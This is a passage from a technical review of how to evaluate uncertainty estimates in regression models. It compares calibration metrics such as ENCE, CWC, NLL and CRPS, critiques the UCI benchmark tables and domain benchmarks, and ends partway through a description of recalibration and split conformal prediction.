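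These differences follow from the formulas. ENCE divides by σ, so it cannot exceed 1 when σ is too large but has no upper limit when σ is too small. If σ were ten times too large, ENCE would be 0.9, slightly better than for the halved σ, while the calibration score would be about 0.59, five times worse than for the halved σ. The two metrics would therefore rank these models in opposite orders, although both are meant to measure calibration.

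### A benchmark of thirteen metrics

Wibbeke and colleagues tested how often such conflicts arise in practice. They added RMSE, sharpness and the pinball loss (a proper score for individual quantiles) to the ten metrics. They used 16 real datasets of 164 to 34,941 cases, on subjects such as concrete strength and power plant output, and generated ten synthetic datasets of 1,000 cases each from noise-free formulas. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of five small neural networks on 70% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

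Because the metrics have different scales, the team compared rankings. For each metric, they ranked the datasets by how well their ensembles performed, from best to worst. They then measured the agreement between rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

On the real data, most metrics fell into two clusters. One contained RMSE, sharpness, NLL, CRPS, the interval score and the pinball loss. The other contained the calibration score, QCE, ENCE and ECPE, which averages the gap between nominal and empirical coverage over several probability levels. ENCE agreed less closely with the rest of its cluster. Correlations between the clusters were sometimes moderately negative. One dataset, for example, ranked among the best on the metrics in the first cluster but last on those in the second.

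The team suggests that the metrics in the first cluster agree because they are proper scoring rules that don't use bins. But sharpness, which is in that cluster, isn't a scoring rule, since it doesn't depend on the outcomes. A simpler explanation is that every metric in the cluster depends heavily on the size of the errors. For perfectly calibrated Gaussian predictions, the average CRPS is 0.564σ, the 90% interval score is 4.13σ, and NLL is 1.42 + ln σ. All three increase with σ, so they rank datasets by how hard the target is to predict. The metrics in the second cluster would be zero for all of these datasets. Much of the conflict between the clusters may therefore arise because they measure different things. That is a good reason not to substitute one for the other, but it doesn't show that either is faulty.

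The conflict matters more when the data stay the same and only σ changes. In a third experiment, the team applied four recalibration methods to the ensembles: Kuleshov and colleagues' relabelling of quantiles, a rescaling of σ, and two more flexible methods, one of them from Song and colleagues. They counted only changes of more than 3% in a metric. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved and another got worse, so researchers who want to present a method as successful can usually find a metric that supports them.

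### Testing the case for ENCE and CWC

None of these experiments can show which metric is right, because nobody knows the true uncertainty of a real dataset. Wibbeke and colleagues therefore created predictions whose uncertainty they knew. They took the true values from the 16 real datasets and drew a prediction around each one from a Gaussian with a known σ. Then they introduced faults in four ways:

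- They multiplied every σ by 0.9.
- They multiplied σ by factors that ran from 0.9 to 1.1 across the dataset.
- They multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9.
- They multiplied the means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and σ by factors from 1.1 to 0.9.

A metric passed if its score worsened by at least 3%. CWC, ENCE and UCE passed most consistently. With the fourth fault, the scores of the other metrics in the second cluster improved on about half of the datasets. The team repeated this case 100 times and found CWC the most stable, with ENCE marginally more reliable than UCE. They recommend ENCE for general use because CWC covers only one probability level and needs a value for η. They also describe ENCE as free of such settings, although a tester has to choose the number of bins. They used 10 bins and got similar results with 7 and 15.

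This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the results on the synthetic datasets, where ENCE had weak to moderate negative correlations with most other metrics. It was the only metric with negative correlations there, and the paper doesn't explain why. Chance is one possibility, because with only ten datasets a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and 300 test cases leave only 30 per bin, well below the 100 the paper suggests. Another possibility is that ENCE penalizes models too lightly when their σ is far too large. A metric that disagrees with other calibration metrics on the cleanest data needs strong support from elsewhere, although the disagreement doesn't prove that ENCE is wrong.

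The test with deliberate faults gives weaker support than it seems to, for three reasons. First, the 3% threshold favours metrics whose best value is zero. If σ is 10% too small, ENCE rises from near zero to about 0.11. CRPS rises by only 0.3%, and NLL by 0.012, which is 0.8% when the errors have a standard deviation of 1 m. Neither rise would reach the threshold, however much data there is. If the errors were measured in centimetres, NLL would be larger, so the same rise would be an even smaller percentage. A fairer test would compare the change with its standard error. With 1,000 predictions, the rise in NLL is about 2.3 times its standard error when the tester compares the two versions case by case.

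The construction also makes some of the "degraded" predictions more accurate. The team drew predictions around the true values, so the predictions scatter more widely than the true values do. Multiplying them by 0.9 pulls them towards zero and changes the mean squared error from σ² to 0.81σ² + 0.01*M*, where *M* is the average squared true value. The error falls whenever σ exceeds about 23% of √*M*. Most proper scoring rules gave these scaled predictions better scores, which the team counts as a failure, but on some datasets the better scores may have been correct. The original predictions left room for improvement because they satisfy quantile and variance calibration but not the stricter distribution calibration.

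Some of the known σ values are almost zero. The team's formula adds random noise to σ and replaces any negative result with a tiny positive constant. For a target with a range of 100 units, this happens to about one prediction in seven. Even a small shift of the mean is then very large relative to σ. ENCE and NLL change sharply because they divide by σ, while CRPS changes much less. This could explain why NLL was the only proper scoring rule that reliably detected the shifted means.

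There is less reason to use CWC than ENCE, because CWC's exponential term makes it double when a good model's coverage falls slightly short of the nominal level. The same term makes CWC very sensitive to a σ that is too small. With 95% intervals, a σ that is 10% too small multiplies CWC's expected value by about 4.5, so it easily passes a 3% threshold.

### An earlier comparison with a different winner

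Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had compared four metrics two years earlier and preferred Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration score, which they call calibration error. The others were NLL, Spearman's rank correlation between σ and the absolute error, and AUSE, a ranking metric common in depth estimation. They generated four datasets from known formulas, so they could calculate every metric for the true distribution as well as for two models. One model was an ensemble, and the other was an energy-based network that can predict distributions of any shape.

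In one dataset, the target followed either of two curves with equal probability. The ensemble predicted their average with a wide distribution. Its calibration error was 0.0229 and its NLL was 0.81, compared with 0.0001 and −0.79 for the true distribution, so both metrics revealed the failure. In another dataset, the test data covered a gap in the training data. The ensemble and the energy-based model both failed there, but the two metrics ranked them differently. The ensemble had the worse NLL (36.4 versus 31.2), and the energy-based model had the worse calibration error (0.0298 versus 0.0145).

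The team chose calibration error mainly because it is stable and easy to interpret. It varied least across test sets of 8 to 65,536 cases, although all four metrics were stable by about 1,000 cases. Its best value is zero, whereas the best achievable NLL is unknown for real data. The team acknowledges that calibration error doesn't show how wrong predictions can be.

In their stereo camera experiment, the average error in disparity (the shift between the two images, used to calculate distance) rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels as they added noise to the images. Calibration error improved from 0.27 to 0.17, so a user who looked only at that metric would have preferred the noisy images, even though NLL more than doubled. The network's training method tends to produce overly wide distributions, so the larger errors probably matched its predicted uncertainty better.

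The team's rejection of Spearman's correlation between σ and error is less convincing. On a dataset in which the true σ varied between 0 and 0.4, the team found a correlation of only 0.03 even for the true distribution, and reports that it approaches zero as the test set grows. But larger values of σ produce larger errors on average. The formula for this dataset implies a correlation of about 0.63 between the logarithms of σ and of the absolute error, so the rank correlation should also be far above zero. The reported value may be due to a mistake in the calculation. Wibbeke and colleagues left this metric out of their own benchmark because of the team's verdict.

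The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they compared different metrics. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tested only four, which did not include ENCE or CWC. They looked for a metric that is stable and easy to interpret, while Wibbeke and colleagues looked for one that reacts to deliberate faults. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues also treat uncertainty as separate from accuracy, whereas Wibbeke and colleagues define calibration to include accurate predictions. In the calibration score, the effects of a shifted mean and a σ that is too large for some cases and too small for others can largely cancel. Wibbeke and colleagues count this against the score, but the earlier study had no test of that kind.

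### Heavy-tailed errors

Neither study examined what happens when a few errors are far larger than the rest. Wibbeke and colleagues removed outliers from all their datasets beforehand and used Gaussian errors in the test where they deliberately introduced faults. Very large errors are common in practice and can dominate any metric that squares them.

Suppose 1,000 predictions have a σ of 1 m and typical errors of 1 m, but one error is 30 m. With ten bins of 100, the RMSE in the affected bin rises to about 3.2 m, and ENCE increases by 0.22. Coverage changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. A second test set from the same source may contain no such error, or three, so ENCE could vary widely between test sets for the same model.

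Pernot's 2024 paper, *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions…*, compared two checks of average calibration. The first compares the mean squared error with the average σ². The second divides each error by its σ and checks whether the average square of the results is 1. On published datasets, the two checks could lead to different conclusions. The first became unreliable when errors or σ values had heavy tails, as they often did. The second was less sensitive to heavy tails, though not immune. Pernot expected ENCE to have the same problem as the first check, because it applies that check within each bin.

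But robustness isn't always an advantage in a safety test. The 30 m error may be the most important case in the dataset, yet it barely affects PICP. A tester can report the largest values of |error|/σ separately, so they stay visible without distorting the average.

### What papers reported in 2026

New papers still don't share a set of metrics. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called HCM, tests it on depth estimation from indoor photographs, and remarks that regression lacks widely adopted benchmarks. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) presents GAPA, which adds uncertainty estimates to a trained network without changing its predictions. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione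 and colleagues, 2026) predicts critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water stops cooling a heated surface effectively and a safety limit in nuclear reactors. *FIRE* (Yu, Sung and Ahmed, 2026) combines many simulations that need little compute with a few that need much more, on 31 problems.

| Paper | Metrics for uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Coverage within 1, 2 and 3σ; a regression version of ECE; Pearson and Spearman correlation |
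| Bergna and colleagues | NLL; CRPS; centered quantile metric |
| Cazzola and colleagues | PICP; area under the calibration error curve; relative informativeness; "uncertainty calibration"; an F-score |
| Yu and colleagues | NLL |

No metric appears in all four papers, so readers can't compare their results. The metrics' names can also be misleading. In Cazzola and colleagues' paper, "uncertainty calibration" is 1 if the true value equals the prediction and falls linearly to 0 at the edge of the interval. If the prediction is 100 and the true value is 105, an interval of ±10 gives 0.5 and an interval of ±20 gives 0.75. Widening an interval that contains the true value raises the score, so the score doesn't measure calibration in any of the senses defined earlier. The paper offsets this with relative informativeness, which rewards narrow intervals, and combines the two in its own metric, the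 F-score.

The choice of metrics also affects which method ranks best. HCM had the highest correlations between uncertainty and error on the depth data. Its Spearman correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.47 for an ensemble and 0.14 for evidential learning. On every other metric, HCM came last among the four methods. Only 91.7% of true values fell within its 3σ limits, compared with 98.8% for evidential learning and the 99.7% expected of a Gaussian model. Choi and colleagues conclude that HCM provides the more reliable uncertainty score. That conclusion is reasonable for sorting predictions by risk, but not for an application that relies on the stated 3σ limit.

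Even two proper scoring rules can disagree. On a dataset of taxi trips, GAPA improved the original network's NLL from 3.775 to 3.112, the best result of the eleven methods, but its CRPS worsened from 3.755 to 4.035, the second-worst result. GAPA doesn't alter the predictions, so both changes must come from the stated uncertainty. The two scores probably disagree because of a small number of very large errors. A larger σ greatly reduces the effect of these errors on NLL, but it improves their CRPS only slightly and worsens CRPS for the many ordinary trips.

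### The case for proper scoring rules

Researchers could end the confusion by agreeing on a proper scoring rule as the main metric. Such a rule rewards stating the true distribution, so tricks that lower calibration error without improving the forecast don't work. Gneiting and colleagues' ideal and climatological forecasters both have a calibration score of zero. But the ideal forecaster has a CRPS of 0.56 and an NLL of 1.42, compared with 0.80 and 1.77 for the climatological one, so both rules rank the ideal forecaster higher. In Levi and colleagues' example, a perfectly quantile-calibrated model with random widths has an NLL of 1.90, compared with 1.42 for a model that always predicts the standard normal distribution. Proper scoring rules also need no bins, and weather forecasters have used them for decades.

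The main drawback is that a single score mixes accuracy with calibration. Suppose model A has Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 m and correctly states a σ of 1 m. Model B's errors are 10% smaller, but it states a σ of only 0.45 m, so its 90% intervals contain the true distance just 59% of the time. B scores better on CRPS (0.549 m against 0.564 m), but A scores clearly better on NLL (1.42 against 2.12). If B kept stating a σ half the size of its actual error spread, its errors would have to be less than 45% as large as A's for it to score better on NLL. Choosing between the two rules therefore means deciding how to weigh accuracy against calibration, which should depend on how serious an overconfident prediction would be in the application.

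A tester can partly separate the two by correcting σ and recalculating the score. In the example of the halved σ, doubling every σ lowers NLL from 2.23 to 1.42. The difference of 0.81 is due to the wrong σ, and the remaining 1.42 reflects the size of the errors. But this reveals only the faults that the chosen correction can remove. In the earlier example of vehicles in daylight and pedestrians at night, all predictions have a σ of 1 m, and the best single multiplier lowers NLL by less than 0.001. The model therefore looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though using the correct σ for each group would lower NLL by about 0.195.

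## The datasets used as tests

Researchers who agree on a metric can still get incomparable results if they apply it to different data. Classification had CIFAR and ImageNet as shared test datasets. The nearest equivalent in regression is a set of ten tables, mostly from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI).

### The UCI tables

Hernández-Lobato and Adams assembled the set for *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2015) to test a new way of training networks that estimate their uncertainty. They split each table at random, with 90% of the rows for training and 10% for testing. They then trained a small network with one hidden layer and recorded its RMSE and log-likelihood (NLL with the sign reversed, so higher is better) on the test rows. They averaged the results over 20 random splits for most tables, five for the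 second-largest, and used a single split for the largest.

| Table | Target | Rows | Inputs | Rows per test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | Resistance of a yacht's hull | 308 | 6 | 31 |
| Boston Housing | House prices | 506 | 13 | 51 |
| Energy | Energy efficiency of a building | 768 | 8 | 77 |
| Concrete | Compressive strength | 1,030 | 8 | 103 |
| Wine | Quality of red wine | 1,599 | 11 | 160 |
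| Kin8nm | Movement of a robot arm | 8,192 | 8 | 819 |
| Power Plant | Electricity output | 9,568 | 4 | 957 |
| Naval | Ship propulsion (simulated) | 11,934 | 16 | 1,193 |
| Protein | Protein structure | 45,730 | 9 | 4,573 |
| Year | Release year of a song | 515,345 | 90 | 51,535 |

The procedure spread quickly because it was public and took little computing, and because the log-likelihood measured uncertainty as well as accuracy. But the smaller datasets have too few rows to show small differences in calibration. Each test set from the yacht data has 31 yachts, and a perfectly calibrated model's 90% intervals should miss about three of them. The standard error of the coverage is 5.4 percentage points, so results of 84% and 95% are both unremarkable. Repeating the split 20 times adds less information than it seems to, because the 620 predictions come from a dataset of only 308 yachts. Calculating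 ENCE with ten bins leaves about three predictions from each test set in each bin.

Small tabular datasets do expose gross calibration failures. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that one method's 95% intervals contained only 25% of the true values in Boston Housing, while another's contained 97%.

Random splitting is another weakness because it gives the training and test rows the same distribution. A good score is therefore no evidence that a model will do well on house prices in a new city or on a new type of concrete.

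### Scores that depend on tuning

The UCI results also depended heavily on how long researchers trained each model. The usual baseline was Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. It makes many predictions for the same input, switching off random parts of the network each time, and uses their spread as the epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani had kept training short to match the running time of the earlier 2015 method. Later researchers trained their own models until performance stopped improving, but several compared them with baseline scores from short runs.

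In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) reran the dropout baseline on nine of the datasets, with 4,000 passes over the training data and a search for better settings. They left out Year, the largest dataset, because tuning on it would have taken too long. On Energy, dropout's RMSE fell from 1.66 to 0.54 and its log-likelihood rose from −1.99 to −1.21. The reported log-likelihood for VMG, a competing method, was −1.06, so more than four-fifths of its apparent lead over dropout came from the difference in training. On Yacht and Concrete, the order of the two methods reversed.

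The tuned baseline had the best log-likelihood on three of the nine datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues describe it as second only to a method called PBP-MV on the others, which is slightly generous, because their own results put it third on Energy, Naval and Protein. Still, tuning changed the same method's results so much that this ten-year-old benchmark gives little support to claims of small improvements.

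The reported margins of error were sometimes wrong too. In a 2016 correction, Gal and Ghahramani wrote that they had overstated their standard errors by a factor of 4.5, reporting a standard error of 0.85 instead of 0.19 for the RMSE on Boston Housing. The factor is close to √20, so they had probably reported the standard deviation across the 20 splits. A standard deviation of 0.85 on an RMSE of about 3 means that which 51 houses are used for testing affects the score far more than most changes of method do.

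### What has replaced the UCI tables

No single collection has become standard. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library for uncertainty methods, still demonstrates regression on UCI data and reports results for Boston Housing and Concrete. The 2026 mixture-model paper uses ten tables and 20 splits, but replaces Power Plant and Year with two others. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses five UCI tables, not including Boston Housing or Concrete. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) takes 21 tables of 1,048 to 9,517 rows from a 2018 paper on decision trees.

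*ScoringBench* (2026), the most ambitious candidate, uses proper scoring rules to evaluate large pre-trained models for tabular data. It gathers regression tables from several public repositories, removes duplicates and keeps only well-formed tasks, all of which anyone can download without an account. If other researchers adopt it, it could settle which scores to report and provide far more variety than ten tables. But like its predecessors, it relies on recorded data, in which the correct uncertainty is unknown.

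### One observed value per input

A row in a table normally contains one outcome. A house with a particular set of features sold once, at one price, and nobody knows how much the price would have varied if the sale had been repeated. The tester can calculate the model's error for that house but has no true σ to compare with the predicted one.

A single prediction error gives very little information about σ. If a distance prediction is off by 1.2 m and the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true σ runs from about 0.5 m to 38 m. Testers have to pool many inputs for a more precise estimate, but pooling allows overestimates of σ on some inputs to cancel underestimates on others.

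Sluijterman and colleagues add that a single dataset is particularly poor at testing epistemic uncertainty. They consider confidence intervals, which should contain the true curve, rather than prediction intervals, which should contain a noisy observation. Suppose the true line is *y* = *ax*, observed with noise, and a method calculates a 95% confidence interval for the slope *a*. The method's intervals contain the true line at every *x* if the slope interval contains the true slope, and otherwise miss it everywhere except at zero. Coverage of the line on any one dataset is therefore 100% or practically 0%, even though the method is perfectly calibrated. The 95% coverage appears only across many repetitions of the experiment, each with new training data.

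Neural networks are more flexible than a straight line, so their errors at different inputs are less closely linked. But the same weights produce every prediction, so an unlucky training set can shift many predictions together.

In most benchmarks, noise hides a method's failure to account for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 m and the model's own error has a standard deviation of 1 m. The combined standard deviation is about 3.16 m. If a method ignores epistemic uncertainty and predicts a σ of 3 m, its 90% intervals still cover 88% of outcomes. A test set the size of Boston Housing's couldn't distinguish 88% from 90%. In a region with little training data, where the model's own error might be 10 m, the same method would be badly overconfident.

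A better log-likelihood doesn't necessarily mean better uncertainty estimates, because log-likelihood also improves with accuracy. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that dropout matched or beat its rivals' log-likelihood on all ten UCI datasets in the original paper, but also had a lower RMSE on nine of them. Its better log-likelihood scores may therefore come entirely from more accurate predictions.

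### Simulations in which the worse method wins

To demonstrate these problems, Sluijterman and colleagues simulated data from a known curve and compared dropout with a bootstrap, which trains 50 networks on resampled versions of the training data and measures how much they disagree. They generated 100 pairs of training and test sets so they could calculate coverage separately at each input across the repetitions.

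With constant noise, both methods' prediction intervals had almost exactly the right coverage in every repetition. Their confidence intervals were much worse, containing the true curve every time at some inputs and hardly ever at others.

The team then made the noise vary with the input. On average, the bootstrap's 90% prediction intervals contained 86% of test values and dropout's contained 83%, so an ordinary test would favour the bootstrap. But the average squared gap between coverage at each input and the nominal 90% was 0.011 for the bootstrap and 0.005 for dropout. Nearly all of dropout's 0.005 comes from its average coverage being seven points too low (0.07² is 0.0049), which suggests that its coverage was similar across inputs and that widening every interval by the same factor would largely correct it. The bootstrap's intervals were too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others,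 so scaling them all by one factor can't correct both errors.

A third simulation left a gap in the training data. This time dropout's coverage was closer to the target, with its 80% intervals reaching 83% coverage in one dataset compared with the bootstrap's 87%. But dropout's confidence intervals became narrower inside the gap and wider where data were plentiful, the opposite of what a user needs. The bootstrap's intervals widened in the gap.

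Finally, the team built a simulated version of Boston Housing. They fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the real prices and treated its output as the true function. They then fitted a second forest to the first one's squared errors, treated its output as the true variance, and drew new prices from these known distributions. Overall coverage of the 80% prediction intervals was a little too high but close to the target in most repetitions. For almost every house, however, the intervals were too wide or too narrow, and their actual coverage typically differed from 80% by 17 or 18 percentage points.

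These results are a weaker objection to benchmarks that use a proper scoring rule instead of overall coverage. Both methods also assumed constant noise, which caused some of their problems with individual inputs. But even a proper score on real data can't measure how far the best method is from the correct uncertainty.

### Synthetic problems with known answers

When the truth is unknown, researchers can construct test problems in which it is known. Schmähling, Martin and Elster propose a systematic way to construct such problems in *A framework for benchmarking uncertainty in deep regression* (2021). They work at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national metrology institute, where stating the uncertainty of a measurement is routine.

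Each problem starts from a list of nonlinear functions, such as sine waves, written *G*(*x*). The designer chooses a coefficient γ for each function, adds up the results and adds Gaussian noise with a known σ:

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(G(x)^{\top}\gamma,\ \sigma^2\bigr)$$

The neural network receives only the inputs *x* and the noisy values *y*. The designer can make the task harder by using faster waves or more input dimensions.

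The team then calculates a reference solution that uses *G* and only has to estimate γ. This is Bayesian linear regression with a flat prior, meaning that it favours no value of γ in advance. At a new input *x*\*, its uncertainty about the true curve is:

$$u(x_*) = \sigma\sqrt{G(x_*)^{\top}\,V\,G(x_*)}, \qquad V = \Bigl(\sum_{i} G(x_i)\,G(x_i)^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

In the simplest case, *G*(*x*) is just *x*. With training inputs of 1, 2, 2 and 4, the sum of squares is 25 and *V* is 1/25. If the noise σ is 3 m, the reference uncertainty is 3 m at *x*\* = 5 and 6 m at *x*\* = 10, so it grows with distance from the data.

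This reference's 95% intervals contain the true curve in exactly 95% of repetitions at every input, not just on average across inputs. It is also the most precise unbiased solution, so if a network's predicted uncertainty is smaller than the reference's, its predictions are biased, its predicted uncertainty is smaller than its typical error, or both. Testers can therefore measure networks against an absolute standard instead of ranking them against each other, although the team doesn't expect a network that lacks *G* to match that standard.

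The experiments compared three kinds of dropout with three kinds of ensemble. For the sine waves, the team trained the networks on 50 points and repeated the training 50 times with fresh noise. As the waves became faster, the dropout networks made larger errors but their estimated uncertainty hardly rose, so coverage fell far below 95%. Two of the ensembles, one trained on resampled data and one on deliberately perturbed inputs, kept coverage near 95%. On the hardest problems their coverage approached 100%, so they overestimated their uncertainty. In a polynomial problem with up to several input dimensions, every network had poor coverage at a test point outside the training range.

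Sine waves and polynomials may not resemble real tasks. The noise is Gaussian and constant, and the team gives its size to every method, whereas real errors are often heavy-tailed and of unknown size. The experiments also test only epistemic uncertainty. A method that works on 50 points on a curve may fail on photographs, or the reverse. When the team later applied a reference solution of this kind to the real Boston Housing data, almost all the networks estimated less uncertainty than the reference, which had rarely happened in the simulations. The most likely explanation is that the reference's assumptions don't hold for house prices.

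Simulating from real data, as in the Boston Housing experiment, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the "truth" is then a random forest fitted to 506 rows. Synthetic tests are best used for screening. An engineer has good reason to distrust a method that is overconfident on an easy problem with well-behaved noise, but success on such a problem is weak evidence that the method's uncertainty estimates will be reliable for driving at night.

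### Benchmarks from drug discovery

Other researchers have instead built benchmarks from the data of one field. In chemistry, *MUBen* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested uncertainty methods on 14 public datasets of molecular properties, six of them for regression. It kept molecules with the same core structure on the same side of the split, so the test molecules were less familiar to the model. Random splits of the same data gave an RMSE about 26% lower on average, which suggests how much the UCI procedure may overstate a model's accuracy.

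The models in MUBen are now dated, but the benchmark was early evidence that a model chosen for its accuracy can have poor uncertainty estimates. On QM9, a dataset of quantum-mechanical properties, Uni-Mol, a large pre-trained model, had a lower RMSE than a simple network (0.0096 compared with 0.0151) but a far worse NLL (0.01 compared with −3.38). The best uncertainty method also depended on the goal. Ensembles improved accuracy most consistently, while two methods that treat the network's weights as random took seven of the eight top places for regression uncertainty.

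Li and colleagues trained each combination three times on one split. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) asked how much repetition a reliable comparison requires. They used 22 datasets on toxicity and on how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes drugs. Nine are regression datasets, and the 22 range in size from 475 to 13,094 compounds. They compared eleven methods: ten based on neural networks, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They recalibrated each method on separate data.

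The study grouped similar compounds and divided the groups into five parts, each of which served once as the test set. It repeated this for ten groupings and five random starting points, which gave 250 scores per method and dataset. In total, the study required 1,826,000 model fits.

An ensemble of dropout networks had the best average rank on all three main scores, but in statistical tests it differed significantly from only some of the ten other methods.

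| Score | Datasets | Rivals separated from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own performance metric | 22 | 6 of 10 |
| Brier score (classification) | 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Interval score (regression) | 9 | 4 of 10 |

The number of datasets was the main limit on the comparison, because each one contributes a single rank however many times the team retrains the models. With nine regression datasets, an average gap of 5.1 places was barely significant, and a gap of 3.3 places was not.

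The tests found some differences between methods on every dataset, but the best method varied. On the interval score, LightGBM and another ensemble each scored best on three of the nine regression datasets, while the overall leader never ranked below fourth. The team cautions that the ten groupings reuse the same compounds, so these tests measure how sensitive the results are to the split and don't show how the methods would perform on new compounds.

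In smaller experiments like those in ordinary papers, with one test set and one starting point, the method with the best interval score matched the full study's leader only 39% of the time. Tuning on one validation split gave the same settings as tuning on all five less than 20% of the time.

### Forecasters who agreed on a score

Some fields have nevertheless agreed on how to score continuous forecasts. Weather centres run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use CRPS to compare the resulting distribution with the observed weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts bases one of its headline measures on CRPS. When Google DeepMind presented its GenCast model in 2024, it could compare the model with the centre's own system using the same score.

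Energy forecasters used the pinball loss in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014). Contestants predicted electricity demand, prices, wind power and solar power, and submitted 99 quantiles for each hour, from 1% to 99%. The organizers released the data in stages, so contestants had to forecast values they hadn't yet seen. For the 90% quantile, each megawatt by which demand exceeds the forecast adds nine times as much to the pinball loss as each megawatt by which it falls short.

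The M5 uncertainty competition of 2020 used the pinball loss to score forecasts of Walmart sales. Entrants predicted nine quantiles of daily sales over 28 days for 42,840 series, ranging from single products in single stores to the total across all sampled products and stores. The organizers scaled the loss on each series by that series' usual day-to-day change and gave more weight to products with higher revenue.

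These fields use similar scores under different names. The pinball loss averaged over evenly spaced quantiles is half the CRPS, so GEFCom2014 in effect used the weather forecasters' score. M5 used fewer, unevenly spaced quantiles, which gave the tails more weight.

All three had a fixed target. A CRPS of 1.5 °C means the same thing to every team forecasting tomorrow's temperature, whereas an average across the UCI datasets has no unit, because they mix house prices with the strength of concrete. Contestants also couldn't tune to the outcomes, because weather produces new ones every day and the competition organizers withheld theirs. This prevents the repeated use of one test set that makes small gains on UCI hard to believe, although it doesn't reveal the true spread, since each day's weather happens only once. Finally, all three had known users, unlike the UCI yacht dataset. A grid operator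 who has to hold reserve power cares about high quantiles of demand, and a retailer loses more from a bad forecast for a popular product.

### The case for domain benchmarks

These examples support the view that each field should have its own benchmark, with data and a score chosen for the intended use. Fredsgaard and colleagues write that the relevant score depends on what the predictions are for. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* provides some experimental support. It defines several families of users with different costs and benefits, and finds that metrics derived from a family's preferences were best at identifying the top three models for that family.

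A shared domain doesn't guarantee agreement on a metric. Of the two chemistry benchmarks, both on molecules, one reports NLL and a calibration error for regression, while the other relies mainly on the interval score. Classification got its common metric from photographs of everyday objects, with no particular user in mind. In forecasting, an organizer or a major weather centre chose the score and others followed, but no body has that authority over regression in general machine learning.

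Domain benchmarks are also limited by how few suitable datasets a field may have. Nine datasets were too few to separate most of the drug-property methods from the best-performing one. Developers of general methods need evidence from several fields, or they may end up with a method that works only for molecules.

The two approaches can be combined, because only part of a benchmark has to be specific to a field. Researchers could report CRPS everywhere and let each field choose its target, its test conditions and any additional score that reflects the consequences of its errors. The field-specific part should matter more for safety-critical uses, and the forecasting competitions are an incomplete model for it because their main scores average over all outcomes. Averaging suits a retailer that can make up for a bad week with a good one. But predicting a thousand parked vehicles well doesn't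 make up for missing a pedestrian, so a driving benchmark would also need separate results for the situations in which errors are most dangerous.

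## Recalibration, coverage guarantees and changed conditions

Engineers can usually correct a model's predicted uncertainty without retraining the model. They run it on held-out data, compare the predicted uncertainty with the actual errors, and adjust all later predictions accordingly. Every such correction relies on the model's errors in use resembling its errors on the held-out data.

### Multiplying σ by one constant

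The simplest correction multiplies every σ by the same number *s*, much as temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by one number. The engineer divides each held-out error by its σ to obtain *z*, and then calculates:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2}$$

This choice of *s* gives the lowest Gaussian NLL on the held-out data. Suppose four predictions have σ values of 1, 1, 2 and 3 m and errors of 2, −1, 5 and 3 m. The values of *z* are 2, −1, 2.5 and 1, their squares average 3.06, and *s* is 1.75. A σ of 3 m therefore becomes 5.25 m.

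A few hundred cases are enough to estimate *s*, since with 200 cases and Gaussian errors its standard error is about 5%. But a single constant can't correct σ if it is too large for vehicles and too small for pedestrians. It is also sensitive to outliers. If *z*² averages 1 over 999 cases, adding one case with a *z* of 30 raises *s* from 1 to 1.38, which widens every interval by 38%.

### Relabelling the quantiles

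Kuleshov and colleagues' relabelling of quantiles can change the shape of the predictive distribution as well as its width. They estimate the new labels with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve, so the quantiles stay in order.

Suppose ten held-out values lie at the 2nd, 4th, 11th, 23rd, 38th, 55th, 71st, 88th, 96th and 99th percentiles of their predicted distributions. One of the ten is at or below the 2nd percentile and nine are at or below the 96th, so recalibration turns the old 2% and 96% quantiles into the new 10% and 90% quantiles. For a prediction of 45 m with a Gaussian σ of 3 m, the 80% interval changes from 41.2–48.8 m to 38.8–50.3 m. The new interval extends further below the prediction than above it, so multiplying σ by a constant could not produce it. Recalibration relabels quantiles the same way for every input, so errors that cancel between groups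 remain.

### Split conformal prediction

The split version of conformal prediction, which is the most practical, has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside *n* other cases as a calibration set.
2. Calculate the absolute error of the model's prediction for each calibration case.
3. Sort the errors and take the *k*-th smallest, *q*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
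4. Add *q* to each new prediction and subtract *q* from it to obtain the two ends of the interval.

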